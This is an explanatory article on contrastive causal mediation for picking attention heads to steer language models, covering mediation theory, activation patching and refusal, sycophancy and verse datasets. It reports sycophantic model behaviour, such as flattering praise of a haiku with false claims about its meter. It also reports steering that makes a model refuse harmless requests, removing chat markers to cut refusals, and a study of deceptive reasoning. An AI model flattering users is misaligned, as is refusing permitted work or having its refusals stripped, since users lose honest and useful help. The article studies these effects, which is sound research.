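# Contrastive causal mediation for steering language models with minimally different prompts

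## Background on steering, attention heads and causal mediation

Contrastive causal mediation is a method for choosing which parts of a language model to intervene on in order to change the kind of text the model writes. It starts from pairs of nearly identical prompts that produce very different responses. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Respond in prose. What is truth?" and "Respond in verse. What is truth?" The prompts differ by one word, but the first produces a short explanation and the second a poem. When the question is "What is time?", the prose answer begins "Time is the unstoppable flow of events" and the verse answer begins "River without end, time flows silent through".

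So changing one word in the prompt has changed almost every word in the answer. If we could identify which parts of the model cause this, we might be able to intervene on those parts alone and get verse from a prompt that asks for prose.

The prose prompt is called the baseline prompt because it produces the ordinary response, and the verse prompt is called the target prompt because it produces the response we want to steer towards. The model's own responses to these prompts are the baseline response and the target response. Two prompts that differ only in one word or one short instruction form a minimal pair.

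### How a prompt becomes a response

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds another vector to the one at each position. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the computation to get the following token.

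Attention heads move information between token positions, while the rest of a layer works on each position separately. At a given position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of information from them, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. Each layer has many heads, and a model with 10 to 14 billion parameters (the range that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues study) has well over a thousand in total. The activation of a head, or of any other component, is the vector of numbers it outputs at one token position.

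Attention heads carry information between tokens. If a prompt asks for verse, the word "verse" can influence the fortieth token of the answer only through attention heads, either directly from the prompt or through the tokens already written. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues rank heads rather than other components for this reason, and because verse is a property of many tokens together. The argument is sensible, but it rests only on the architecture. Components that work on a single position may also help turn prose into verse, and a ranking of heads alone cannot show whether they do.

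The method also needs a way to put a number on a whole response. Write $p$ for the prompt and $r_1, \dots, r_T$ for the tokens of the response. The probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi(r \mid p) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(r_t \mid p, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have a joint probability of 0.01 and a log-probability of about −4.6. For a response of 128 tokens, each with a probability of one half, the joint probability is roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁹ and the log-probability is about −89, which is easier to handle. An increase of 1 in log-probability makes a text about 2.7 times as probable.

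We can compute this sum for any text, including one that the model would never write from the given prompt. For the poem, we run the model once on the prose prompt followed by the poem, and record the probability of each token in the poem given the text before it. This requires no text generation. The result measures how likely the model is to write that particular poem, even though it would normally write prose from this prompt.

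### Steering, and the problem of where to steer

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour at run time without changing its weights. The basic form, used in *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), adds a fixed vector $v$ to an activation $h$, giving $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector usually comes from a contrast between activations. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) traces this practice to Turner and colleagues, who in 2023 subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for its opposite (such as "Love" and "Hate"), and to Rimsky and colleagues, who in 2024 averaged such differences over many examples and got more robust vectors.

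It is not fully settled why adding a vector to a model's activations steers its output. One common account, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a model encodes a concept as a direction in activation space, so moving the activations along that direction makes the concept more likely to show in the output. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, build on this account but acknowledge that the precise reason steering works remains unclear.

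Once we have a vector for verse, we still have to choose where in the model to apply it, and there are many layers and many more heads. The obvious method is trial and error, where we steer at one place, let the model write, and check whether the result is verse. For some behaviours, a simple program can do the checking. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues mention earlier work that looked for the word "wedding", or for the phrase "As an AI" as a sign of refusal. This doesn't work for verse or sycophancy (agreeing with users or flattering them), because no single token identifies either one.

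A person or a second language model therefore has to judge each result. In an earlier workshop paper, *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues object that such judgments are costly and give only coarse feedback. With a thousand heads and fifty prompts, there would be fifty thousand texts to generate and judge. The coarseness probably matters more. The judge would label the output "still prose" for most heads, including heads that had moved the model partway towards verse. The log-probability of the poem measures this partial movement, since it can rise long before the model would generate a poem itself. To determine which movement to attribute to which head, the method borrows from medical statistics.

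### Total, direct and indirect effects

A cause can affect an outcome both directly and through other variables, called mediators. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a drug that treats a disease but also gives some patients headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease or change how well the drug works. Part of the drug's effect on recovery may therefore come through aspirin, the mediator in this example.

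Write $Y(x, z)$ for a patient's recovery under treatment $x$ and aspirin dose $z$, with $x = 1$ for the drug and $x = 0$ for no drug, and $Z(x)$ for the dose that this patient would take under treatment $x$. Pearl's definitions then amount to three comparisons with the untreated patient:

$$\text{total} = Y(1, Z(1)) - Y(0, Z(0))$$
$$\text{direct} = Y(1, Z(0)) - Y(0, Z(0))$$
$$\text{indirect} = Y(0, Z(1)) - Y(0, Z(0))$$

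The total effect is the change in the patient's condition when he is given the drug and takes aspirin as he pleases. The direct effect is the change when he is given the drug but his aspirin is held at the dose he would have taken without it. The indirect effect is the change when he is not given the drug but is given as much aspirin as he *would* have taken on it, so that any change is due to the aspirin. The indirect effect was the hard one to define, because holding the aspirin fixed blocks the indirect route, but no variable in the example can be held fixed to block the direct one. Pearl remarks that the notion of an indirect effect had seemed to lack operational meaning.

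Estimating these quantities from real patients is harder still. In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, Robins and Greenland (1992) showed that the usual method, statistical adjustment for the intermediate variable, can give biased estimates. They also showed that randomising the drug is not enough to separate the two effects, even in a crossover trial, where each patient receives both treatments in turn. If the drug and aspirin interact in causing the outcome, randomising both is still not enough. Pearl, drawing on their work, explains that nobody can find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would take on the drug without treating him, and then he is no longer untreated. Researchers therefore have to make further assumptions about how the variables depend on one another.

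The direct and indirect effects also need not add up to the total effect. In an example adapted from Pearl, a patient takes aspirin only when he is on a drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin, which does nothing alone. He recovers with the drug and stays ill without it, so the total effect is 1. The direct effect is 0 because he stays ill if given the drug without aspirin, and the indirect effect is 0 because he stays ill if given aspirin without the drug. The two effects always sum to the total in a linear system, but language models are not linear, so there is no reason to expect the indirect effects of their attention heads to be shares of a fixed total.

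### Mediation inside a language model

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this scheme to gender bias in language models. The prompt corresponds to the drug, a component of the model to the aspirin, and the model's output to recovery. After a prompt such as "The nurse said that", a model may give "she" a much higher probability than "he". Replacing "nurse" with "man" shifts the balance. (The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) calls this replacement "set-gender".) To find how much of the shift passes through a given neuron or attention head, one leaves "nurse" in the prompt, sets that component to the value it takes when the word is "man", and measures the pronoun probabilities again.

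The conference version, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), explains that the study intervened on the model because many existing methods could detect whether a model's internal vectors contained some piece of information but not whether the model used it. One such method is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. It may distinguish verse from prose very accurately at a head whose output doesn't affect what the model writes next.

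Vig and colleagues found that the effects were concentrated in a small part of the network in the models they examined, which is encouraging for steering with few components. They also found the effects to be synergistic, with some components amplifying or repressing the bias, so it is risky to interpret each component's effect in isolation. Later researchers applied mediation analysis to grammatical agreement, factual recall and arithmetic, where the answer comes down to one or a few tokens, such as a pronoun or a number. The contrastive method's main contribution is to extend the analysis to outcomes that don't come down to a few tokens, such as a poem.

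The transfer is attractive because the obstacle in medicine largely disappears. An experimenter can run the same model, with its weights fixed, under both conditions. In activation patching, the experimenter records a head's output on the verse prompt, then runs the prose prompt and replaces the head's own output with the recorded one. The recorded output corresponds to the dose that the untreated patient would have taken, which no clinician can observe. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) contrasts neural networks with weather, brains and economies, because experimenters can measure and set the small parts of a network "with perfect precision and accuracy". *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) computes all three effects by activation patching, with whole layers as mediators.

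The patched run is exactly the one the experimenter specified, but it may not be one that any ordinary prompt would produce, because a single head behaves as if the prompt had asked for verse while the prompt and every component before that head are in the prose condition. The experimenter also has to decide which run to start from. Geiger and colleagues define the indirect effect in the opposite direction from Pearl, starting with the changed input and setting the mediator back to its old value. The patient above needs both the drug and aspirin, so if the aspirin is taken away while he is on the drug, he does not recover at all. His indirect effect is therefore 1 under this definition, but 0 under Pearl's. Loosely speaking, Pearl's direction tests whether the mediator is enough to bring about the change, and the reverse direction tests whether the change depends on it. The contrastive method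 follows Pearl's direction, which suits its purpose because steering also starts with an ordinary prompt and tries to bring about the change.

### The contrastive method and its history

Aruna Sankaranarayanan, Amir Zur, Atticus Geiger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell first presented contrastive causal mediation on 19 July 2025, at a workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML, a large machine learning conference. The workshop abstract already contained the central idea, which is to take two contrasting texts, compute the difference between their probabilities, and estimate how interventions on activations change that difference. A full preprint followed on 17 February 2026 under the name generative causal mediation, or GCM, with experiments on refusal, sycophancy and verse. A second version, with a new title, appeared on 1 April 2026. The detailed numbers for GCM here and below come from the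 February version.

The 2025 workshop paper reported that all three variants of its score consistently beat the baselines at finding attention heads suitable for steering. In the February preprint, this holds for every variant except the one that switches heads off instead of patching them.

Before any scoring, the experimenter writes the pairs of prompts and lets the model answer each prompt. The rest of the procedure has five steps, here with the verse example:

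1. Run the model on the baseline prompt, "Respond in prose. What is truth?"
2. During that run, replace the output of one attention head with the output of the same head on the target prompt, "Respond in verse. What is truth?"
3. Measure how far the replacement raises the probability of the target response, the poem, relative to that of the baseline response.
4. Repeat this for every head and every pair, and rank the heads by the size of the effect.
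5. Take the heads at the top of the ranking, some chosen percentage of the total, and steer with those.

Steps 1 to 4 are measurement and need a target prompt for every baseline prompt. Step 5 has to work without one, because steering is meant to change the response to new prompts that have no paired target. The experimenter therefore builds the steering vectors in advance from the collected pairs. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues present GCM as a way to choose where to steer and make no particular claim about how, so the same ranking of heads can be used with quite different methods of changing their outputs.

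## How the prompt pairs are built

Any difference between the two prompts of a pair can affect an attention head's score, so the ranking of heads can only be as good as the pairs. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues built three datasets of 50 pairs each and used the same prompts for all three models (SOLAR-10.7B, OLMo-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B).

| Behaviour | Baseline prompt | Target prompt | Swapped words |
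|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Instructions to plant a flower. | Instructions to plant a bomb. | Different in every pair |
| Sycophancy | Here's a haiku: … I love this haiku. Critique it for me. | Here's a haiku: … I hate this haiku. Critique it for me. | Always "love" and "hate" |
| Verse | Respond in prose. What is truth? | Respond in verse. What is truth? | Always "prose" and "verse" |

### The three datasets

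The researchers wrote the refusal pairs by hand. Each pair contains a harmless request, which the model answers helpfully, and a harmful one, which it refuses. The two requests differ by one word. Because the target response is a refusal, successful steering makes the model refuse requests it would normally fulfil. In one example from the preprint, a steered model apologises and declines to write a speech promoting peace. This behaviour would be undesirable in a product, but it is easy to recognise.

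The sycophancy pairs use haiku from the website Tempslibres, with its owner's permission, each placed in a fixed template. The user claims to love or hate the poem and then asks for a critique. An impartial critic would give much the same verdict either way, but a sycophantic model praises the poem after "love" and finds fault with it after "hate". One of the haiku reads "spring rain - / as the doctor speaks / i think of lilacs". When the user loves it, the model's critique consists entirely of praise, including praise for following the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern, although the lines have two, five and five syllables. These pairs only work on a model that is already sycophantic, because a model that ignored the user's opinion would write two similar critiques, leaving no contrast to trace.

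For the verse dataset, the researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for 1,000 questions that have no objective answer and that a language model would not generally refuse and could answer in about 30 words. The dataset needs only 50. Each question appears under two system prompts (instructions placed before the user's message) that differ only in their last word.

### What fifty pairs average out

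"Flower" and "bomb" differ in how dangerous they are, but also in spelling, frequency and the subjects they bring to mind. A single pair can't show which of these differences a head responds to, so the method averages each head's score over all 50 pairs.

Using a different swap in every pair helps rank heads that respond to harmful requests in general above heads that respond to a single word. Suppose one head responds to harmful requests of every kind and scores 1 on each of 50 pairs. Another responds only to the word "bomb", so it scores 1 on one pair and 0 on the other 49. Their averages are 1 and 0.02, so the first head ranks far above the second.

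The sycophancy pairs cannot separate heads in this way. A head that responds to the user's low opinion of the poem would score on all 50 pairs, and so would a head that responds only to the word "hate". Separating them would require varying the wording, for example by using "adore" and "detest" in some pairs, rather than just adding more haiku. The poems vary, so the effect of a head that responds to rain or lilacs averages out. Likewise, the subject of the question averages out in the verse dataset, but "prose" and "verse" appear in every pair.

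The same reasoning applies to the activations from which the experimenter later builds steering vectors. For one head, write the difference between its activations on the two prompts of pair $i$ as $c + w_i$, where $c$ comes from the concept and $w_i$ from the particular words. The average over the dataset is

$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}(c + w_i) = c + \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} w_i$$

If the word-specific parts $w_i$ are unrelated to one another and similar in size, their average over 50 pairs is only about $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 14%, as large as one of them. But if every pair swaps the same two words with the same effect, every $w_i$ equals the same vector $w$, and the overall average is $c + w$ however many pairs there are.

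Averaging over the pairs removes only the differences that vary from pair to pair. If most of the harmful words in the refusal pairs named weapons, for example, anything specific to weapons would remain in the average along with harmfulness. Having many pairs also doesn't support the separate assumption that the two prompts in each pair differ in only one concept.

### How the model writes the responses

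The model answers every prompt with greedy decoding, always picking the most probable next token. The same prompt therefore gives the same response every time, so any difference between the two responses in a pair must come from the swapped word. With random sampling, some of the difference could be due to chance. Each response is 128 tokens long, or a little under a hundred English words.

Before any intervention, a second language model, the judge, checks that the concept is present in the target response and absent from the baseline response by rating its agreement with a statement. For verse, the statement is that the response is in verse. For refusal, it is that one response shows more hesitation about answering than the other, and for sycophancy, that one offers more suggestions for improvement or points out more flaws. The comparative statements are a weaker check because the judge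 can use them to confirm that the critique after "hate" is harsher than the critique after "love", but not that the critique after "hate" is free of flattery.

Each response serves as the reference for the opposite prompt, so nobody has to write reference answers. Using the model's own poem has an advantage over using a human's, because the model does write that poem when asked for verse. A poem by Keats might be improbable because of its vocabulary or spelling, and the method would then credit heads for verse when they only made old-fashioned words more likely.

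### Why only one word changes

Changing only one word keeps the subject of the two prompts the same. If the baseline prompt were "What is truth?" and the target prompt were "Write a sonnet about the sea", the responses would differ in subject as well as form. Heads that carry information about the sea would then score highly in a search for heads that produce verse. Using the same question in both prompts prevents this.

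A one-word swap also keeps the token positions lined up. If "prose" and "verse" are one token each, "truth" is the seventh token in both prompts of the verse pair, counting the instructions and question but not the markers that models put around messages. The experimenter can therefore copy a head's output at "truth" from one run to the same position in the other.

The two runs are identical before the swapped word because a head reads only its own position and earlier ones, so copying activations there changes nothing. In the verse prompts, the swap comes early, so activations can differ throughout the question. In the haiku prompts, the swap comes after the poem, leaving only "this haiku. Critique it for me." between the swapped word and the response.

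The two prompts align only if the swapped words have the same number of tokens. Suppose a tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, keeps "flower" whole but splits "firework" into "fire" and "work". In "Instructions to plant a firework near the house", every token from "near" onwards is one place later than in the flower version. Copying by position would put the head's output for "work" where the output for "near" belongs, and every later position would also be off by one.

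Several recent studies leave out prompt pairs whose token counts differ. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which examines how models recover from corrupted inputs, uses position-by-position patching only for replaced and misspelled words, because its other corruptions change the number of tokens. Even among these, it excludes any example whose two versions differ in length. *What's in a Name?* (2026) compares prompts about real drugs with prompts containing invented variants of the names, and keeps a set only if the names match in token count and the full prompts do too. Since models split words into tokens differently, *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) checks separately for each model whether a pair is eligible for single-token patching. GCM's datasets also need matching lengths, so each swap has to replace one token with one token in all three models.

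Sometimes unequal lengths are unavoidable. *The Point of No Return* (2026) copies activations from an honest continuation of a model's reasoning into a deceptive one, and the two are whole sentences with different wording. When the honest sentence is too short, the study adds more honest sentences, then copies the activations token by token, in order. But the fifth token of one sentence may be unrelated to the fifth token of the other. A minimal pair avoids this problem at every position except the swapped one.

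At the swapped position, a head's output may differ between the two prompts just because the input word is different. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which studies how models complete patterns of arbitrary words, such as ABA or ABB. For example, "cup door cup" follows the first pattern and "door cup cup" follows the second, but both end in "cup". If copying a head's output at the third word from one prompt to the other changes the model's answer, the identity of that word cannot be the reason. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, use pairs of this kind on small models that they trained themselves. They also found an effect at the end of the prompt, but they note that it is ambiguous because the input word there differed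 between the two prompts.

Yang and colleagues also built pairs in which the pattern stays fixed and the words swap places, so that separate tests identify the heads that track the pattern and the heads that fetch the word. GCM's datasets contain no such second set. For verse, such a set might consist of prompts that mention the word "verse" but still ask for prose, which would help to separate heads that respond to the word from heads that respond to the request.

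Keeping so much fixed means that the contrast misses heads that both responses need. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) discusses this limitation in a study of the same ABA and ABB patterns. In the smallest of three models, copying the outputs of the selected heads from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with one example raised accuracy on ABA from 17% to 88%. The model reached 99% when given the ten-example prompt itself. Wessel thinks the remaining gap is likely due to heads in early layers that support both rules, which a contrast between the rules misses.

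The equivalent in the verse task would be a head that keeps the answer grammatical or on topic, whether it is prose or verse. Missing such a head does little harm when choosing where to steer, since interfering with it would probably damage the text before it produced a poem. But it means the top-ranked heads are those that make the difference between prose and verse, not all the heads the model needs to write verse.

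### Replacing a word or adding noise

An experimenter can create a contrast without writing a second prompt. One way is to set a head's output to zero. Another is to add random noise to the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) of the important words. The experimenter then copies activations from the clean run into the noisy run, one component at a time, to see which ones restore the right answer.

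Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise with replacing words. They set the noise's standard deviation to three times that of the token embeddings, following earlier work by Meng and colleagues. One of their tasks uses sentences such as "After Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a bag to", where the right continuation is "Anna". Across 500 such prompts, adding noise to the repeated name lowered the probability of the right answer from 0.481 to 0.129.

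The noise makes the model much less likely to answer "Anna", but it does not make any other answer correct. If we replace the second "Tom" with "Anna" instead, the sentence is still ordinary English and the correct answer becomes "Tom". With two definite answers, we can measure how far a patch moves the model from one to the other. Zhang and Nanda had to take the wrong answer from the replaced prompt to compute the same measure for the noisy one. Where their prompts were symmetric, they also used each prompt in a pair once as the clean version and once as the corrupted one.

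The choice between the two methods matters because, as Zhang and Nanda found, they can pick out different components of the same model. One possible reason is that noise removes nearly all information about the word, including the fact that it is a name. A head that only signals the presence of a name would help restore the answer after noise, but it would do nothing after a swap of one name for another, because its output is the same for both. Noisy embeddings are also unlike anything that text produces, so the later layers receive a kind of input that was absent from training, and their response to it may tell us little about what they normally do.

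Word replacement avoids this second problem in the two original runs because both prompts are ordinary text. The patched run still has the problem because it mixes those two runs.

The contrastive method can hardly use noise, because adding noise to the word "prose" would not make the model write a poem, so there would be no target response whose probability we could measure. The experimenter needs a second prompt instead. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), citing Miller and colleagues, says that this counterfactual prompt "essentially defines the task". If we pair "Respond in prose" with "Respond in verse", we are looking for heads that control literary form. If we kept the same questions but paired "Respond in English" with "Respond in French", we would be looking for heads that control language, and there is no reason to expect the same ranking.

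### Which pairs enter the dataset

A pair is useless if the model responds to both prompts in the same way, so researchers filter their pairs. When the answer is a single token, they can do this using the model's probabilities. Yang and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.9 on both prompts. Wessel instead kept pairs in which the correct token was the most probable one on both prompts, because two of the three models rarely reached 0.9 with fewer than four examples in the prompt, even when they answered correctly. *What's in a Name?* required the probability of the answer to be more than 0.1 higher with the real drug name than with the fully altered one, and ended up with 168 sets of prompts.

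Such filters can leave very few pairs. In a follow-up test, Wessel used letter puzzles such as turning "b c d" into "a c d", which the smallest model solved only 17.6% of the time when given two examples. Wessel planned to use 200 pairs per condition, but in one condition only 4 passed the filter with two examples and none passed with one.

For models that process both images and text, researchers build minimal pairs by removing one object from a photograph. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) erase the object and use an image-editing model to fill the gap with plausible background. They keep the pair only if the model under study finds the object in the original image but not in the edited one. The second condition is needed because a model may report an absent object when the rest of the scene suggests it, such as a kettle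 in a kitchen.

Since each model fails on different images, Schaumlöffel and colleagues use only the objects that pass the test in all three of their models. This leaves 2,248 of 6,403 annotated objects (about 35%), and they patch individual heads on 50 images from this set. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the same design to questions about objects' relative positions, with up to 50 pairs per model. They keep pairs in which the model answers correctly for the original image and does worse once the object is gone, partly because models tend to say yes to yes-or-no questions.

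These filters are reasonable because without them much of the average would come from pairs with no effect to explain. They don't distort the measurement for any pair that remains, since the experimenter still runs the same model on both prompts. But if about a third of the objects pass, the average describes only that third, and these are probably the cases in which the model relies most clearly on the object itself.

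The selection in GCM's datasets is less visible because much of it happens when the researchers write the prompts. They wrote the refusal pairs so that changing one word would draw the opposite response. This excludes requests that the model would answer with either word or refuse with either word, and requests that are harmful only because of how several sentences combine. In the sycophancy pairs, the user states an opinion of a poem in one word. These pairs leave out users who repeat a factual mistake until the model gives in, and users who never state an opinion but clearly hope for praise.

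The results therefore describe behaviours that a single word can switch on or off. How well the selected heads work on other prompts has to be tested separately. One-word behaviours may also be favourable cases for the method. When one word decides the response, all the relevant information enters at one position. It can influence the response only through heads that attend to that position, or to later positions that have already received the information, so a few heads could easily carry most of the influence. If a behaviour depends on cues scattered through a long conversation, the information enters in many places, and there may be no small set of heads that carries most of it.

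## The assumption that one yes-or-no variable separates the prompts

Averaging over fifty pairs preserves any difference that all the pairs share. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues represent this difference as a single variable between the prompt and the response in a causal graph for each task. For refusal, the variable is whether the request is harmful. For sycophancy it is the user's opinion, and for verse it is the style. Each variable has two values. Its value on a baseline prompt produces the baseline response, and patching in its value from the target prompt produces the target response instead.

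The ranking of heads doesn't depend on these graphs, because we can compute a head's score for any two prompts that draw different responses, however the prompts differ. The graphs matter when we interpret the top-ranked heads, for example by saying that they carry harmfulness or make the model sycophantic. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues present the graphs as hypotheses and acknowledge that each is "one of several possible abstractions" of its task.

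### Why several graphs can fit the same model

For this caveat they cite *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which studies how researchers test whether a network implements a given algorithm. In such a test, the experimenter picks the part of the network that supposedly holds one of the algorithm's variables, replaces its activations with those from a run on another input, and checks whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Since a variable may be spread over many neurons, the experimenter usually first transforms the activations with an invertible function called an alignment map, swaps some of the transformed coordinates, and transforms the result back.

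Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm fits every network, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
4. The network's parts can be matched to the algorithm's steps in the right order.
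5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means that different inputs produce different activations, so a complicated enough map can determine which inputs are involved. The third means that the map can then select an activation that produces whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map then does the computation we wanted to find in the network, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting.

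Their experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. They used sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and an algorithm with one inner variable for the order of the names. With non-linear maps, the swaps came out as predicted almost every time, even in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. A linear map came close only in a fully trained model. The non-linear maps also failed when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences, so testing on new material offers some protection.

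GCM is much less exposed to this problem because it doesn't fit a map. It copies a head's entire output unchanged, which is closest to the simplest case in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, swapping plain neurons. That case generally gave the worst fit in their main task, as we would expect if the more flexible maps themselves produced some of the fit in the other cases. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a high-scoring head is an artefact.

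Several graphs fit GCM's data for a simpler reason. If every target prompt is harmful and the model refuses them all, "harmful" and "refused" have the same value on every prompt in the dataset, so a graph with either variable predicts the same result for every swap.

The two variables could also form a chain, in which harmfulness causes the decision to refuse and the decision causes the response. Patching the decision alone then makes the model refuse, and so does patching harmfulness, because that changes the decision. In the ideal case, a head that carries either variable gets the full score, even though the two heads have different functions.

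### Refusal: recognising harm and declining to help

Replacing "flower" with "bomb" in "Instructions to plant a flower" changes at least four things. The topic moves from gardening to explosives, "plant" now means to hide rather than to put in soil, the request becomes harmful, and the model refuses. Other pairs swap other words, so the topic and the sense of "plant" should largely average out, but harmfulness and refusal change together in all 50 pairs.

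Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for a difference between harmfulness and refusal in three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's message. Removing those markers lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 58.9%.

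To find out whether each position encodes harmfulness or refusal, they used harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the instruction, the accepted harmful requests mostly resembled other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they resembled other accepted requests, although in Llama 2 they did so only in later layers. The refused harmless requests mostly resembled other harmless requests at the end of the instruction and other refused requests at the end of the prompt.

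Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them averaged about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet in Llama 3, at the best layer for each, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse 94% of harmless requests and the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. Someone who looked only at Llama 3's refusals could hardly have told the two interventions apart.

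To separate harmfulness from refusal, the researchers added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model was supposed to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The first result is hard to explain as a push towards refusal, because the answer moved away from "No". The second is weaker evidence, because "No" is also a way of refusing, so steering along the refusal direction might favour it regardless of whether the model judged the request harmful.

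Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, separated recognition of harm from refusal by disabling the attention heads that an existing algorithm had identified as critical for refusal. To get a direction for recognising harm, they trained a probe to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in the modified model. To get a direction for refusal, they measured how disabling the heads changed the activations, and trained another probe to distinguish the change on harmful prompts from the change on harmless ones. The similarity between the two directions went from about −0.9 in early layers to roughly the level of random vectors in late ones. However, this method assumes that the disabled heads carry the refusal but no information about harm. If they also carry information about harm, the refusal direction will include it.

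They also steered three models along the recognition direction on 100 ambiguous prompts, which have both an innocent and a harmful reading.

| Model | Prompts read in the harmful sense | Share of those that the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 93.8% |

Wu and colleagues claim that changing what a model recognises does not trigger refusal. This fits Llama, which mostly answered in the harmful sense and added a warning, but the other two models nearly always refused once they read a prompt as harmful.

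If GCM's models resemble Mistral and Qwen2.5 in this respect, heads that carry harmfulness and heads that carry the decision to refuse would both rank high. In Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' preprint, a steered model refuses to write a speech promoting peace, and either kind of head could have caused this. The refusal includes the phrase "content that could be perceived as promoting or glorifying violence". The steering may have made the request seem violent, or the model may have produced the usual wording of a refusal. Asking Zhao and colleagues' extra question while steering the selected heads could help decide between these explanations.

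### Sycophancy: two opinions, and agreement with both

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues say that the sentiment of the user's opinion mediates the haiku task, which seems right. But they call the task "sycophancy reduction", which is a different claim. If the model is telling each user what they already think, the criticism after "I hate this haiku" is as sycophantic as the praise after "I love this haiku". The pair then contrasts agreement with two different opinions and contains no example of a non-sycophantic response.

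After steering, the model criticises the lilac haiku even though the user loves it. The model may be judging the poem independently, or it may be giving the critique it would give to someone who hated the poem. One way to tell is to steer the same heads when the user *does* hate the poem. If the poem is good, a model that judges independently would defend it, while a model that responds as if every user hated the poem would still criticise it.

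*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tests steering on 25 topics, such as whether cats are better than dogs and whether the Earth is round, with the user taking each side in a separate conversation. Testing only one side can make a model look more sycophantic than it is. The model agreed 90% of the time when the user said books are better than movies, but it disagreed about as often when the user preferred movies.

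Buchan built a steering vector for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by subtracting the model's average activation when it agreed from its average activation when it disagreed. If this vector removed only deference to the user, the model should still agree with true statements. If it pushed towards disagreement in general, agreement with true statements should fall as much as deferential agreement. The result was in between. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, agreement began at 93% and fell by 89%. For correct statements of well-established fact, such as that the Earth is round, it began at 96% and fell by 14%.

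Steering reduced agreement more on topics where the model had more readily agreed with both sides beforehand, with a correlation of 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. The model's activations differed between sycophantic and factual agreement, but the steering vector projected equally onto both, so steering with it could not target just one of them.

These numbers come from one compressed model and one vector applied to a whole layer. That vector also contrasts agreement with disagreement, while GCM's pairs contrast love with hate, so we can't expect the same percentages from GCM's heads. We could easily run the same evaluation on GCM, since the haiku dataset already contains both opinions of every poem.

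### Verse: the instruction and the form

In the verse pairs, one head might carry the instruction (that the system prompt contained the word "verse"). Another might carry the form of the response, for example that a line should end here and rhyme with the one before last. The instruction probably comes before the form in the chain, so both heads could score highly.

Success on new questions does not show which kind of head we have found. If steering inserts the information that the user asked for verse, the rest of the model can answer any question in verse, as it does for an ordinary request. A better test is to ask for verse in other words ("Answer as a poem") and see whether the same heads score highly. We could also give no instruction, begin the response with two lines of a poem, and find which heads make the model continue in verse.

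Form consists of several properties. Without steering, the model answers "What is sorrow?" with a definition in two full sentences. With steering, it writes four short lines that rhyme "rain" with "again", use images instead of a definition, and begin with a line that lacks a subject ("hides in shadows"). One style variable covers all of these changes, but separate heads could be responsible for each. The judge is asked only whether the response is in verse, so its answers would not show whether they are.

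### Whether the shared words cancel out

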